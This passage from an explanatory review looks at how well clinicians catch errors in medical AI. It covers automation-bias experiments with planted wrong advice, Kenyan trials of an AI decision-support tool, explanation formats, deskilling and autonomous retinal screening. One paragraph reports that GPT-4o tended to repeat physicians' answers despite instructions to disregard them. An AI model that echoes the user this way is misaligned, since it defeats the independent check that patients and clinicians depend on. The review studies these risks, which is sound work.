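When clinicians answered first, they were less accurate than the AI alone in three of the four tasks. In the MRI study, seeing the AI's answer barely changed their results. When clinicians saw the AI's answer with the case, they were more accurate than the AI alone in both studies with this setup. They can't have simply copied the AI, because that would only have matched its score. In the ECG study, people who were right about half the time on their own still improved on the AI by 12 points, the opposite of what we would expect from the meta-analysis of 106 experiments.

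The X-ray study is the best example here of review working even when the clinician answers first. The orthopedists and the AI were about equally accurate, and together they were about 10 points more accurate than either alone. One reason may be that they made different mistakes. If the clinicians' errors had been unrelated to the AI's, the two would have agreed about two-thirds of the time in both the X-ray and bowel video studies. They agreed on 61% of the X-rays but 74% of the bowel videos. They were often wrong about the same videos, so there was less for either to correct. With only 18 X-rays, though, the difference could partly be luck.

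The last column of the table is for a protocol in which one clinician answers without seeing the AI's answer. If the clinician and the AI agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second clinician decides, also without seeing the AI's answer. Cabitza and colleagues simulated this protocol by drawing clinicians' first answers at random from their data, rather than running it live.

Having a second clinician settle disagreements between the first clinician and the AI worked for MRI scans and failed for ECGs because clinicians were much more accurate on the MRI scans. On those scans, a clinician is right 76% of the time and the AI 80%. If their errors are unrelated, both are right on about 61% of scans and exactly one is right on another 34%. The second clinician settles 76% of those disagreements correctly, which adds 26 points and brings the total to 87%. On ECGs, the second clinician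 is right only 54% of the time, which is little better than chance. For the bowel videos, the same calculation predicted 89%, but the simulation gave 85%, probably because the clinicians and the AI made so many of the same errors.

This arrangement also takes less clinician time than having two clinicians read every case. In the MRI study, the first clinician's reading matched the AI's on 68% of scans, so a second clinician would have to read only the other 32%, though every scan would still need at least one clinician.

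Other evidence favors showing the AI's answer early, though less strongly. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, an analysis of 52 clinical studies, found that clinicians benefited more from AI when they saw the case and the AI's output together than when they made a judgment first. Junior clinicians benefited more than senior ones, and clinician-AI teams rarely outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the order did not significantly affect overall scores, but physicians who saw the AI's analysis first did about 9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

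Part of the reason in that trial was that when physicians answered first and pasted their answers into the chat, the AI tended to repeat them, despite instructions to disregard them. In a sample of these cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses also appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. An AI that repeats a physician's answer is much less likely to correct it. Hospitals could avoid this by hiding the clinician's answer from the AI until it has finished its own analysis.

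None of this proves that showing the AI's answer first is safer. Clinicians who see it early may also accept it when it is wrong, and this would not show in the average score if the AI were usually right.

### AI Consult in Kenya

All the trials discussed so far used written or recorded cases. The largest tests with patients took place at Penda Health, a private network of clinics in Nairobi and neighboring Kiambu. Clinical officers provide most of its care. They have three years of academic training and treat everything from coughs to high blood pressure, often with no senior colleague to ask.

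Penda's AI Consult runs inside the electronic medical record. Whenever a clinician finishes a field such as the history, diagnosis or medication, OpenAI's GPT-4o checks the notes and returns a color. Green means it found no problem. Yellow means it has a comment, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a warning about a problem, such as an unnecessary antibiotic prescription. The clinician has to acknowledge the warning before continuing but doesn't have to follow the advice.

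*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) covered 39,849 visits at 15 Penda clinics and compared clinicians who had a decision support tool, AI Consult, with clinicians who did not. Independent physicians checked notes from the visits for errors. Clinicians with AI Consult made 32% fewer errors in taking the history, 10% fewer in choosing tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. This amounts to one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. The effect grew after Penda began actively encouraging clinicians to use the tool.

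Clinicians also seem to have learned from it. The share of visits in which their first draft triggered a red warning fell from 45% to 35% during the study.

In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. The study's main weakness is that the physicians judged care from the notes, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write better notes could make care look better than it was. Korom and colleagues work for Penda and OpenAI, which had an interest in the result.

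Researchers outside both companies led the next study, the Kenyan trial that Sumant Ranji cites. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 of their patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants who didn't know which group each patient was in phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. A panel of family physicians then decided which patients had a treatment failure, such as coming back with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or having a missed diagnosis.

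Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The trial is compatible with anything from a 45% reduction in the odds to an 8% increase.

### Why the two Kenyan figures disagree

AI Consult looks slightly harmful in the raw counts but helpful after adjustment, probably because the two groups had different mixes of clinics. Agweyu and colleagues randomized clinicians, so each group's patients came from the clinics where its clinicians worked. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while the Pipeline clinic had 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics for reasons unrelated to AI, such as sicker patients, the group with more patients from those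 clinics will look worse.

An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result:

| | Treatment failures with AI | Treatment failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 16 of 400 (4%) |
| Clinic B | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

AI cuts the failure rate by a quarter at each clinic, but the overall failure rate is higher with AI because most patients treated with AI went to the clinic where treatment fails more often. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

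The trial's statistical model avoids the problem by allowing a separate failure rate for each clinic and each clinician, so a few busy clinicians with unusual results can't dominate the comparison. When the researchers estimated the effect at each clinic, 14 of the 16 estimates favored AI Consult, although each was very uncertain.

The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide, but it doesn't show that the tool worked. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. Their best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Preventing five failures per 1,000 would be well worth the model's average cost of four US cents per patient, but a trial of this size could easily miss an effect that small. They report that detecting modest differences in rarer events, such as deaths and hospital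 admissions, would take more than 100,000 patients.

The notes again improved with AI. Among 2,000 visits the panel reviewed, the odds that the clinician recorded an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. But clinicians could copy the AI's suggestions into their notes, so the panel may partly have been grading text that GPT-4o wrote. Appropriate antibiotic prescribing, a closer measure of the care patients receive, did not improve.

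The panel also reviewed 1,000 of the red warnings. It judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered their choice clinically justified in 284 of the 1,000 cases. Like the kidney specialists who kept their own wrong diagnoses, these clinicians often didn't fully use good advice.

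The trial can't show whether the AI would have done better alone, because it had no group in which the AI decided without a clinician. Including one would have been difficult, since GPT-4o worked entirely from what the clinical officers had asked, examined and written down. AI Consult also reverses the roles in the review formula. The clinician makes the decision and the AI checks it, so the Kenyan studies measure how well software catches clinicians' errors. Measuring how well clinicians catch the software's errors in real care would require a trial in which the AI writes every patient's plan and clinicians review a randomly chosen subset of the plans before they take effect.

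## Do clinicians notice AI errors, and do explanations help?

A good AI system is usually right, so researchers would have to wait a long time to learn how often clinicians catch its mistakes. In many experiments, researchers therefore plant errors. They give clinicians a mixture of right and wrong advice without telling them which is which, then measure how much the wrong advice affects the clinicians' answers.

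Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of commission, a clinician acts on wrong advice. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease care, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and one case in ten led to unnecessary drugs. In an error of omission, the software flags nothing, and the clinician overlooks something she would have noticed without the software.

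### Wrong advice on mammograms and brain scans

The best-known experiment on errors of commission is by Dratsch and colleagues. Sánchez (2026) describes it in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram had a suggested rating, which the researchers had prepared but the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

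| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. The table compares good advice with bad advice rather than with no advice, so part of each gap may be there because good advice helped readers.

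The experiment is better evidence that radiologists can be misled than of how often it happens at work. Nothing depended on their answers, and 30% of the test suggestions were wrong, a far higher error rate than that of the software hospitals use. At that rate, an inexperienced reader gets about 62% of mammograms right. If only 5% of suggestions were wrong and she reacted to them the same way, she would get about 77% right. Readers who rarely see an error may also trust the software more, which would make each remaining error harder to catch. AI can still help readers overall even if it misleads them when it is wrong. In a Swedish screening trial that Sánchez describes, AI support raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women.

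*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* isolates the harm better, because nine readers assessed the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the software marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery wall) that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI and 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. Nine readers are too few to conclude that experts are immune, especially given the mammogram results.

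Doctors may be no more easily misled by an AI system than by a human expert. In another experiment that Sánchez reports, researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

### Cancers the software missed

AI prompts can make it harder for a reviewer to catch what the software overlooks. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. Their eye movements changed only when the prompts were wrong.

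The study was small and deliberately included more AI errors than readers would normally see. If the effect is real, though, a radiologist who reads a scan with the AI's marks already on it isn't an independent safety check. Decision referral avoids this problem because she reads the scan before seeing any marks.

### Wrong answers from a language model

When AI marks a spot on an image, a radiologist can recheck it in seconds. A language model's wrong diagnosis comes with fluent reasons, and checking it can take as much thought as making the diagnosis. Sánchez suggests this difference could explain why AI has helped more with finding lesions than with open-ended diagnosis, though nobody has tested the idea directly.

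*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomized trial, gave 44 physicians from Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All of them had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically, and they could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians got the original recommendations, and the other half got a set with deliberate errors in three of the six.

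Physicians with the original advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the altered advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the original advice and 76.1% with the altered advice. These averages include the three cases in which the researchers did not alter the advice. If the advice on those cases worked equally well in both groups, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases that contained them. About 70% of participants chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who read the errors may have been larger.

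The course didn't make these physicians safe, but Sánchez points out that it may still have helped, since the trial had no untrained physicians for comparison. The trial also had no group without AI, so some of the gap between the groups reflects good advice that only one of them received.

### Mistakes that doctors would have made anyway

A doctor who gives the same wrong diagnosis as the AI may have reached it without the AI's influence. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) measured this in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to all of them but displayed its suggestions on the doctor's screen in only 140.

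The assistant's leading suggestion was wrong in 51 of the consultations where the doctor could see it. The doctor's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 29 of these (57%). When the wrong suggestion was hidden, the doctor's first diagnosis still matched it in 19 of 47 consultations (40%), so automation bias does not explain the whole 57%. The adjusted difference of 17 points was not statistically significant.

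The 40% is a problem for clinician review even if automation bias plays no part in it, because a doctor who independently makes the same mistake as the software can't correct it.

Doctors might learn to distrust a faulty system by watching what happens to their patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this with an invented drug for an invented disease. In their first experiment, 105 physicians each saw 60 imaginary patients. They read that an AI had classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. Physicians saw each patient's result right after deciding whether to treat.

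The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labeled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Afterwards, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the right answer was 50 for both. At those treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 48% of the others, because more of the first group got the drug. This helps explain the ratings, since a physician who noticed only how many patients recovered would think the labels were right. In a second experiment, the physicians failed to realize that the drug didn't work.

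Real doctors have far more information about their patients than a label, so they have other chances to spot a bad classification. But hospitals can't assume that experience will correct a wrong rule if staff treat patients according to it.

### What different explanations show

An explanation could help if it gave the clinician something to check. Clinical AI offers several kinds, and they reveal different things.

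A heat map colors the parts of an image that most affected the software's output. It can show that the software responded to the lower left lung, but not whether the software mistook a harmless shadow for pneumonia.

A list of influential factors is more common for software that works with numbers, such as a program that recommends insulin doses. Suppose the program would give a typical patient 10 units. High blood sugar alone would add 4 units, high body weight alone would add 2, and the two together would add 8. SHAP, a widely used method, gives each factor its average contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. Blood sugar adds 4 units if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, so its share is 5. Weight adds 2 or 4, so its share is 3. The shares add up to the 8 extra units but don't show that the two factors reinforce each other. A related method lists 4 units for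 blood sugar, 2 for weight and 2 for the combination. Neither method can show whether 18 units is the right dose.

Language models can write two other kinds of explanation. One is a differential diagnosis, which lists possible conditions, usually with the most likely first and a short reason for each. The other is step-by-step reasoning, or chain of thought, which goes from the patient's findings to a single conclusion.

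All these explanations can mislead clinicians about how the software reached its answer. Sánchez notes that heat maps and factor lists are usually approximations that another program calculates after the prediction. A tiny change to the input can alter them, and two methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. A language model's written reasoning may not match the process that produced its answer either. Persuasive reasoning may raise a clinician's trust without making her better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

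Findings on whether explanations help are mixed. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies, 13 of which tested whether explanations changed clinicians' performance. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept the AI's advice when it was wrong. In two others, clinicians trusted the AI less after it explained a wrong answer, which is the desired effect.

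Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reported more favorable results. Of 53 studies that dealt with explanations or displays of uncertainty, 38 reported benefits for interpretability and accuracy, while 22 found that some formats added mental effort or encouraged over-reliance, so some studies must have found both. The two reviews counted different things, and a clinician can find an output easier to interpret without being better at spotting its errors.

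### Step-by-step reasoning for 101 radiologists

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared the written formats directly in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They recruited 101 US radiologists with an average of almost 14 years' medical experience. Each diagnosed the same 20 patients, giving 2,020 assessments. The cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, and each had a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. Radiologists typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list.

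The researchers randomly assigned each radiologist to one of four groups. One group worked without AI, and the other three saw GPT-4's output as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a differential of five diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning. The researchers did not remove GPT-4's mistakes. Some agreement rates in the table are ranges because they depended on whether the explanation was also right.

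| | No AI | Diagnosis only | Differential | Step-by-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 24 | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| GPT-4's first diagnosis right | – | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | – | +5.0 points | +2.5 points | +12.2 points |
| Agreed with GPT-4 when it was right | – | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Agreed with GPT-4 when it was wrong | – | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

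Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant compared with no AI. Results with step-by-step reasoning were also 7.2 points higher than with the diagnosis alone and 9.7 points higher than with the differential diagnosis.

Radiologists who saw a differential agreed with a wrong first choice at least twice as often as those who saw either of the other formats. The differential might be expected to help, since doctors learn to list alternatives so that they don't settle on one diagnosis too soon. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options make the list seem complete, so radiologists stop looking for a sixth.

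They also conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. The comparison with the differential supports this, but the comparison with the bare diagnosis doesn't. Radiologists accepted about 30% of wrong diagnoses that came with full reasoning, and 25 to 31% of those that came with almost none. The reasoning group did better than the bare-diagnosis group because GPT-4 was right slightly more often and because radiologists followed its correct diagnoses more often. They followed correct diagnoses more often when the reasoning contained errors (94%) than when it was sound (91%), which doesn't suggest that they were checking each step.

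The wrong diagnoses also differed between formats. GPT-4 made four errors with step-by-step reasoning and seven with the differential diagnosis, and some of the extra errors may have been easier to believe.

To separate the effect of format from the accuracy of the advice, Spitzer and colleagues compared only the cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were equally right or equally wrong in all three formats. Radiologists got 77.6% of these cases right without AI, 89.6% with a bare diagnosis, 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 95.8% with a differential. Step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage, and the differential scored slightly higher. Spitzer and colleagues object that this comparison leaves out the cases where AI support made the most difference. It is also small, since the percentages suggest that only about eight of the 20 cases qualified. A regression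 on all the cases, which adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right, still favored step-by-step reasoning.

The experiment therefore gives a fairly good reason not to show a radiologist five diagnoses from a model that is often wrong, but a much weaker reason to think that written reasoning exposes the model's errors. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians diagnosed patients with rare blood diseases, then tried again after seeing a model's answer and a third time after seeing its reasoning. When the model's answer was biased, their second attempts often stayed the same or got worse, and seeing the reasoning didn't change this. The estimates are extremely imprecise, but they go against Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion.

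### Good doses with nonsense reasons

In all these experiments, a wrong answer usually came with wrong reasons. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) kept the software's ordinary advice and changed only the reasons. The program recommends insulin doses for hospital patients and lists the factors behind each dose. Three specialists had corrected the way it produces these lists, for example by ruling out explanations in which a rise in blood sugar was given as a reason for less insulin.

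Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 patients without help, then with the program's dose, and then with both the dose and the explanation, with at least a week between rounds. Their average distance from an expert panel's dose was 1.14 units without AI, 1.01 with the dose alone and 0.89 with the dose and explanation. Adding the explanation did not significantly improve accuracy over the dose alone, and some of the gain could be practice, since the clinicians were seeing the same patients for the third time. Confidence rose from 7.2 out of 10 to 7.8 and then 8.5. Only the less experienced clinicians became significantly more accurate, but the more experienced ones also became more confident.

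For ten cases, He and colleagues shuffled the program's list so that it paired each factor with another factor's effect. Experts checked that the result made no medical sense, and nobody told the clinicians about the change. The program's benefit shrank and in some cases reversed, and junior clinicians were affected most.

Explanations can therefore do harm even when the advice is unchanged. The kind of harm is less clear, because the study's benefit score combines the accuracy of the dose with the clinician's confidence. A doctor who becomes less sure of the dose after reading a nonsensical explanation is reacting sensibly, but her score goes down. With eight clinicians and ten cases, the experiment can't separate that loss of confidence from cases where the explanation led a doctor to abandon a good dose.

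### Skill after months with AI

Clinicians' ability to notice AI errors also depends on how well they can work without the software. The main evidence that this unaided skill can fade comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software draws a box around suspicious spots on the video. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma.

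Sánchez recounts a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of four Polish centers that introduced such software. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found adenomas in 28.4% of these examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

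This drop is what we would expect if doctors had come to rely on the boxes, but the study was observational, so the drop may have other causes. The study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI or patients to have unaided examinations. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, and three months is too short to rule out seasonal changes or to show that any loss lasts. The association remained after statistical adjustment, but adjustment can only account for differences that the researchers recorded.

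*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same effect in Norway and didn't find it. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The study measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

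| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Inexperienced doctors found more polyps while the software was on. Afterwards, neither group's detection rate differed significantly from its starting rate. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors and three of the six experienced ones ended with lower rates than they started with, about as many as would be expected by chance.

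The two studies can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once the software is gone. Or the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have come to depend on it, since it didn't raise their detection rate. The Norwegian measure also leaves out the smallest polyps, where detection software tends to help most, so a loss of skill at finding those would not have shown up.

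Neither result is much evidence about people who learn with AI from the start. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with the software later performed better colonoscopies, but the study was retrospective and included only six doctors. There is even less evidence on skills such as diagnosis, which are harder to measure than finding a polyp. Deskilling remains a plausible risk supported by one worrying study, and a hospital that expects its clinicians to take over from AI has good reason to check whether they can still work without it.

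### What may help

The simplest proposal is for clinicians to judge a case before they see the AI's answer. They then have their own opinion to compare it with, and they keep practicing their own judgment. The kidney trial offers some support, because incorrect suggestions almost never changed an answer that a doctor had got right. But every doctor who used AI in that trial answered first, so the trial can't show how many would have answered incorrectly if they had seen the suggestion at the start.

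Trials that compared showing clinicians the AI's answer before or after they gave their own have mostly found that seeing it first gives equal or better accuracy. Everett and colleagues found this for GPT-4, and so did the one study of order in Jackson and colleagues' review. However, Everett and colleagues planted no errors, and their model usually gave good answers, so the trial mainly measured how well physicians used good advice. Clinicians who judge first probably catch more of the AI's errors but use less of its good advice. If so, judging first makes most sense when the software is new to a hospital or often wrong. Nobody seems to have run the experiment that would settle this, which would plant errors and assign clinicians to one order or the other.

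Another approach is to tell clinicians which answers to doubt. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light with a numerical accuracy rating averaged from three language models of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

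This is the most promising result so far, because it comes from a randomized trial with a recent model. But the traffic light would probably work less well in practice than it did in the trial. The researchers inserted the errors by hand, so other models had a fair chance of spotting them. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, models that learned from similar text may make the same one and show a green light. Also, half of the recommendations in the trial were wrong. When errors are rarer, warnings are less useful because a larger share of them are false alarms.

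Showing clinicians that an AI is confident can also do harm. Jackson and colleagues describe a study in which displaying the AI's certainty improved clinicians' diagnoses overall but made them worse when the AI appeared highly certain. Too many warnings, on the other hand, risk leading clinicians to reject correct advice. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, warns of this tendency, which it calls "algorithmic aversion". A hospital testing a warning system therefore has to count the correct advice that clinicians reject as well as the bad advice they catch.

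To monitor skills, Sánchez proposes that hospitals regularly measure how clinicians perform without AI and track how often they disagree with it. A colonoscopy unit could measure unaided performance by switching the software off for a random sample of examinations and comparing each doctor's detection rate with her earlier one. Patients examined without AI might lose some benefit, and a doctor who performs only a few such examinations a month would need a long time to build up a reliable rate. Sánchez acknowledges that nobody has yet shown that these measures work as safety indicators.

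## How autonomous systems have performed in controlled settings

When no clinician sees the case, an autonomous system has to be accurate enough by itself and identify the cases it shouldn't decide. Systems that grade photographs of the eye have one of the longest records. Companies and hospitals have also tried automation with chest X-rays, skin lesions, insulin pumps and ventilators.

### From a photograph to a referral

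Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, is a leading cause of blindness among working-age adults. Treatment works best early, so guidelines recommend regular eye exams, but fewer than half of US patients with diabetes get them as often as recommended.

IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, moves the retinal examination into the primary care clinic. In the procedure described in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018), a staff member with four hours' training takes four photographs of the patient's retinas. One algorithm checks within seconds whether the images show the right area and are sharp and well exposed. If they aren't, the operator tries again, using drops to widen the pupils if necessary. A second algorithm looks for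 signs such as bleeding and fatty deposits and combines them into a single result.

If the software detects more than mild retinopathy, the patient should see an eye specialist. If it does not detect it, the next examination is due in a year. If the photographs are still too poor, the software gives no result. The FDA authorized it only for adults aged 22 and over who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy.

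The pivotal trial of IDx-DR enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites. Its reference standard was demanding, because a specialist reading center graded photographs that covered more than twice as much of the retina as those the software used. Among the 819 patients with results from both the software and the reading center, IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. In 2018 it became the first autonomous diagnostic AI the FDA had authorized in any field of medicine.

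IDx-DR missed 25 of the 198 patients with more than mild disease, but none of the 16 with proliferative retinopathy, an advanced form in which fragile new vessels grow. A miss delays treatment by a year if the patient returns on schedule, and by longer if, like many patients, she doesn't.

The software also screens for only one disease. Six patients in the trial had an enlarged hollow in the optic nerve, a possible sign of glaucoma, and got no referral. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of them had glaucoma. In *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, an ophthalmologist who examined patients in the usual way noted risk factors involving the optic nerve or eye pressure in 24% of them, though these were not diagnoses. Replacing a yearly visit to an ophthalmologist with a photograph removes that wider check, but only for patients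 who were making those visits.

### Accuracy in later trials and in routine use

Newer products need less from the operator. AEYE-DS, for example, uses only one photograph of each eye. In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (2026), Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, most of whom work for the company that makes AEYE-DS, report a sensitivity of 92 to 93% and a specificity of 89 to 94% in three trials. About 40% of the positive results in the first trial were still false alarms, because only 12% of the patients had the disease.

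The largest report from routine use comes from southern India, where Google's system, ARDA, has screened more than 600,000 people. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, drew a random sample of photographs about once a quarter and had US ophthalmologists grade them independently. Among 4,537 patients at 45 sites, ARDA's sensitivity for severe or proliferative retinopathy was 97.0% and its specificity was 96.4%. ARDA underestimated the disease in four patients, but they were still referred because it graded them as moderate, which was the threshold for referral.

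These figures leave out photographs that were too poor to grade, and the sample included only photographs on which all three graders agreed, so it was probably easier to grade than the full workload. Much of the program was also not autonomous. An ophthalmologist reviewed each case remotely at the vision centers and examined every patient at the hospitals. Only the diabetes clinics relied on the photograph and ARDA's grade alone. Most of those 600,000 people may therefore have had a clinician who could catch ARDA's errors. This doesn't inflate the accuracy figures, because they compare ARDA's own grades with the independent ones.

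Another system did much worse at a community health center in Moga, also in India. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, its sensitivity was 78.9% for retinopathy that needed a referral and only 26.5% for macular edema, a sight-threatening swelling of the central retina.

Screening products differ widely in accuracy, even when they read the same photographs. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* reviews two comparisons. In the first, seven algorithms read photographs of almost 24,000 US veterans, and their sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%. A later comparison tested eight systems on about 200,000 screening visits in London. All eight caught at least 95.8% of proliferative disease, compared with 96.4% for the human graders who read the photographs first, but the share of healthy patients they wrongly flagged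 ranged from 4.3% to 61.4%. If England's national program used one of these systems to clear patients without disease, human graders would have 26% to 77% fewer visits to grade, depending on the system.

England still relies on human graders, though Scotland has used automated triage since 2011. The UK National Screening Committee, which advises the UK's governments on screening, does not currently recommend automated grading, but it opened a consultation on new evidence in May (UK NSC, 2026). According to AOP's *UK National Screening Committee consults on use of AI* (2026), that evidence supports testing the software in real NHS services to find out how it affects patients, staff and costs. The English studies evaluated an arrangement in which people would grade every photograph the software flags and recheck a sample of those it clears.

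### Photographs the software can't grade

The share of patients who leave without a result varies widely. *AI-Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care* (Atta, 2026) reports that, at the Ontario clinic described below, all 13 patients without a result were referred to an ophthalmologist. *Real-world integration of an autonomous artificial intelligence system for diabetic retinopathy screening* (Gil, Arad and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of AEYE-DS without eye drops in a hospital's diabetes and hormone clinic.

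| System and setting | Source | No result |
|---|---|---|
| AEYE-DS, first company trial | Dvey-Aharon and colleagues | 0.9% |
| IDx-DR, pivotal trial | Abràmoff and colleagues | 3.9% |
| AEYE-DS, hospital outpatient clinic | Gil and colleagues | 4.3% |
| EyeArt, Ontario clinic | Atta | 6.4% |
| ARDA, routine use in India | Brant and colleagues | 20.9% |

Sending patients with ungradable photographs to a specialist is safe but expensive. In the Indian sample, ARDA classified 947 photographs as ungradable and found moderate or worse retinopathy in 674, so poor photographs accounted for more referrals than retinopathy did. The ophthalmologists could not grade 596 photographs in the sample, so they could grade at least 351 of those ARDA rejected. Google had made the quality check strict to protect diagnostic accuracy. Older patients were affected most, with about a third of those over 60 getting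 no result, probably in part because of cataracts.

The system in Moga had the opposite fault and rejected too few eyes. Trained human graders found 50 of 686 eyes impossible to grade, 21 of them because of a cataract. The software rejected only four eyes, none of them with a cataract, so it gave results for at least 46 eyes that the graders could not grade. A clinic that looked only at the share of patients with a result would have judged it the better product.

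### Whether patients reach an eye clinic

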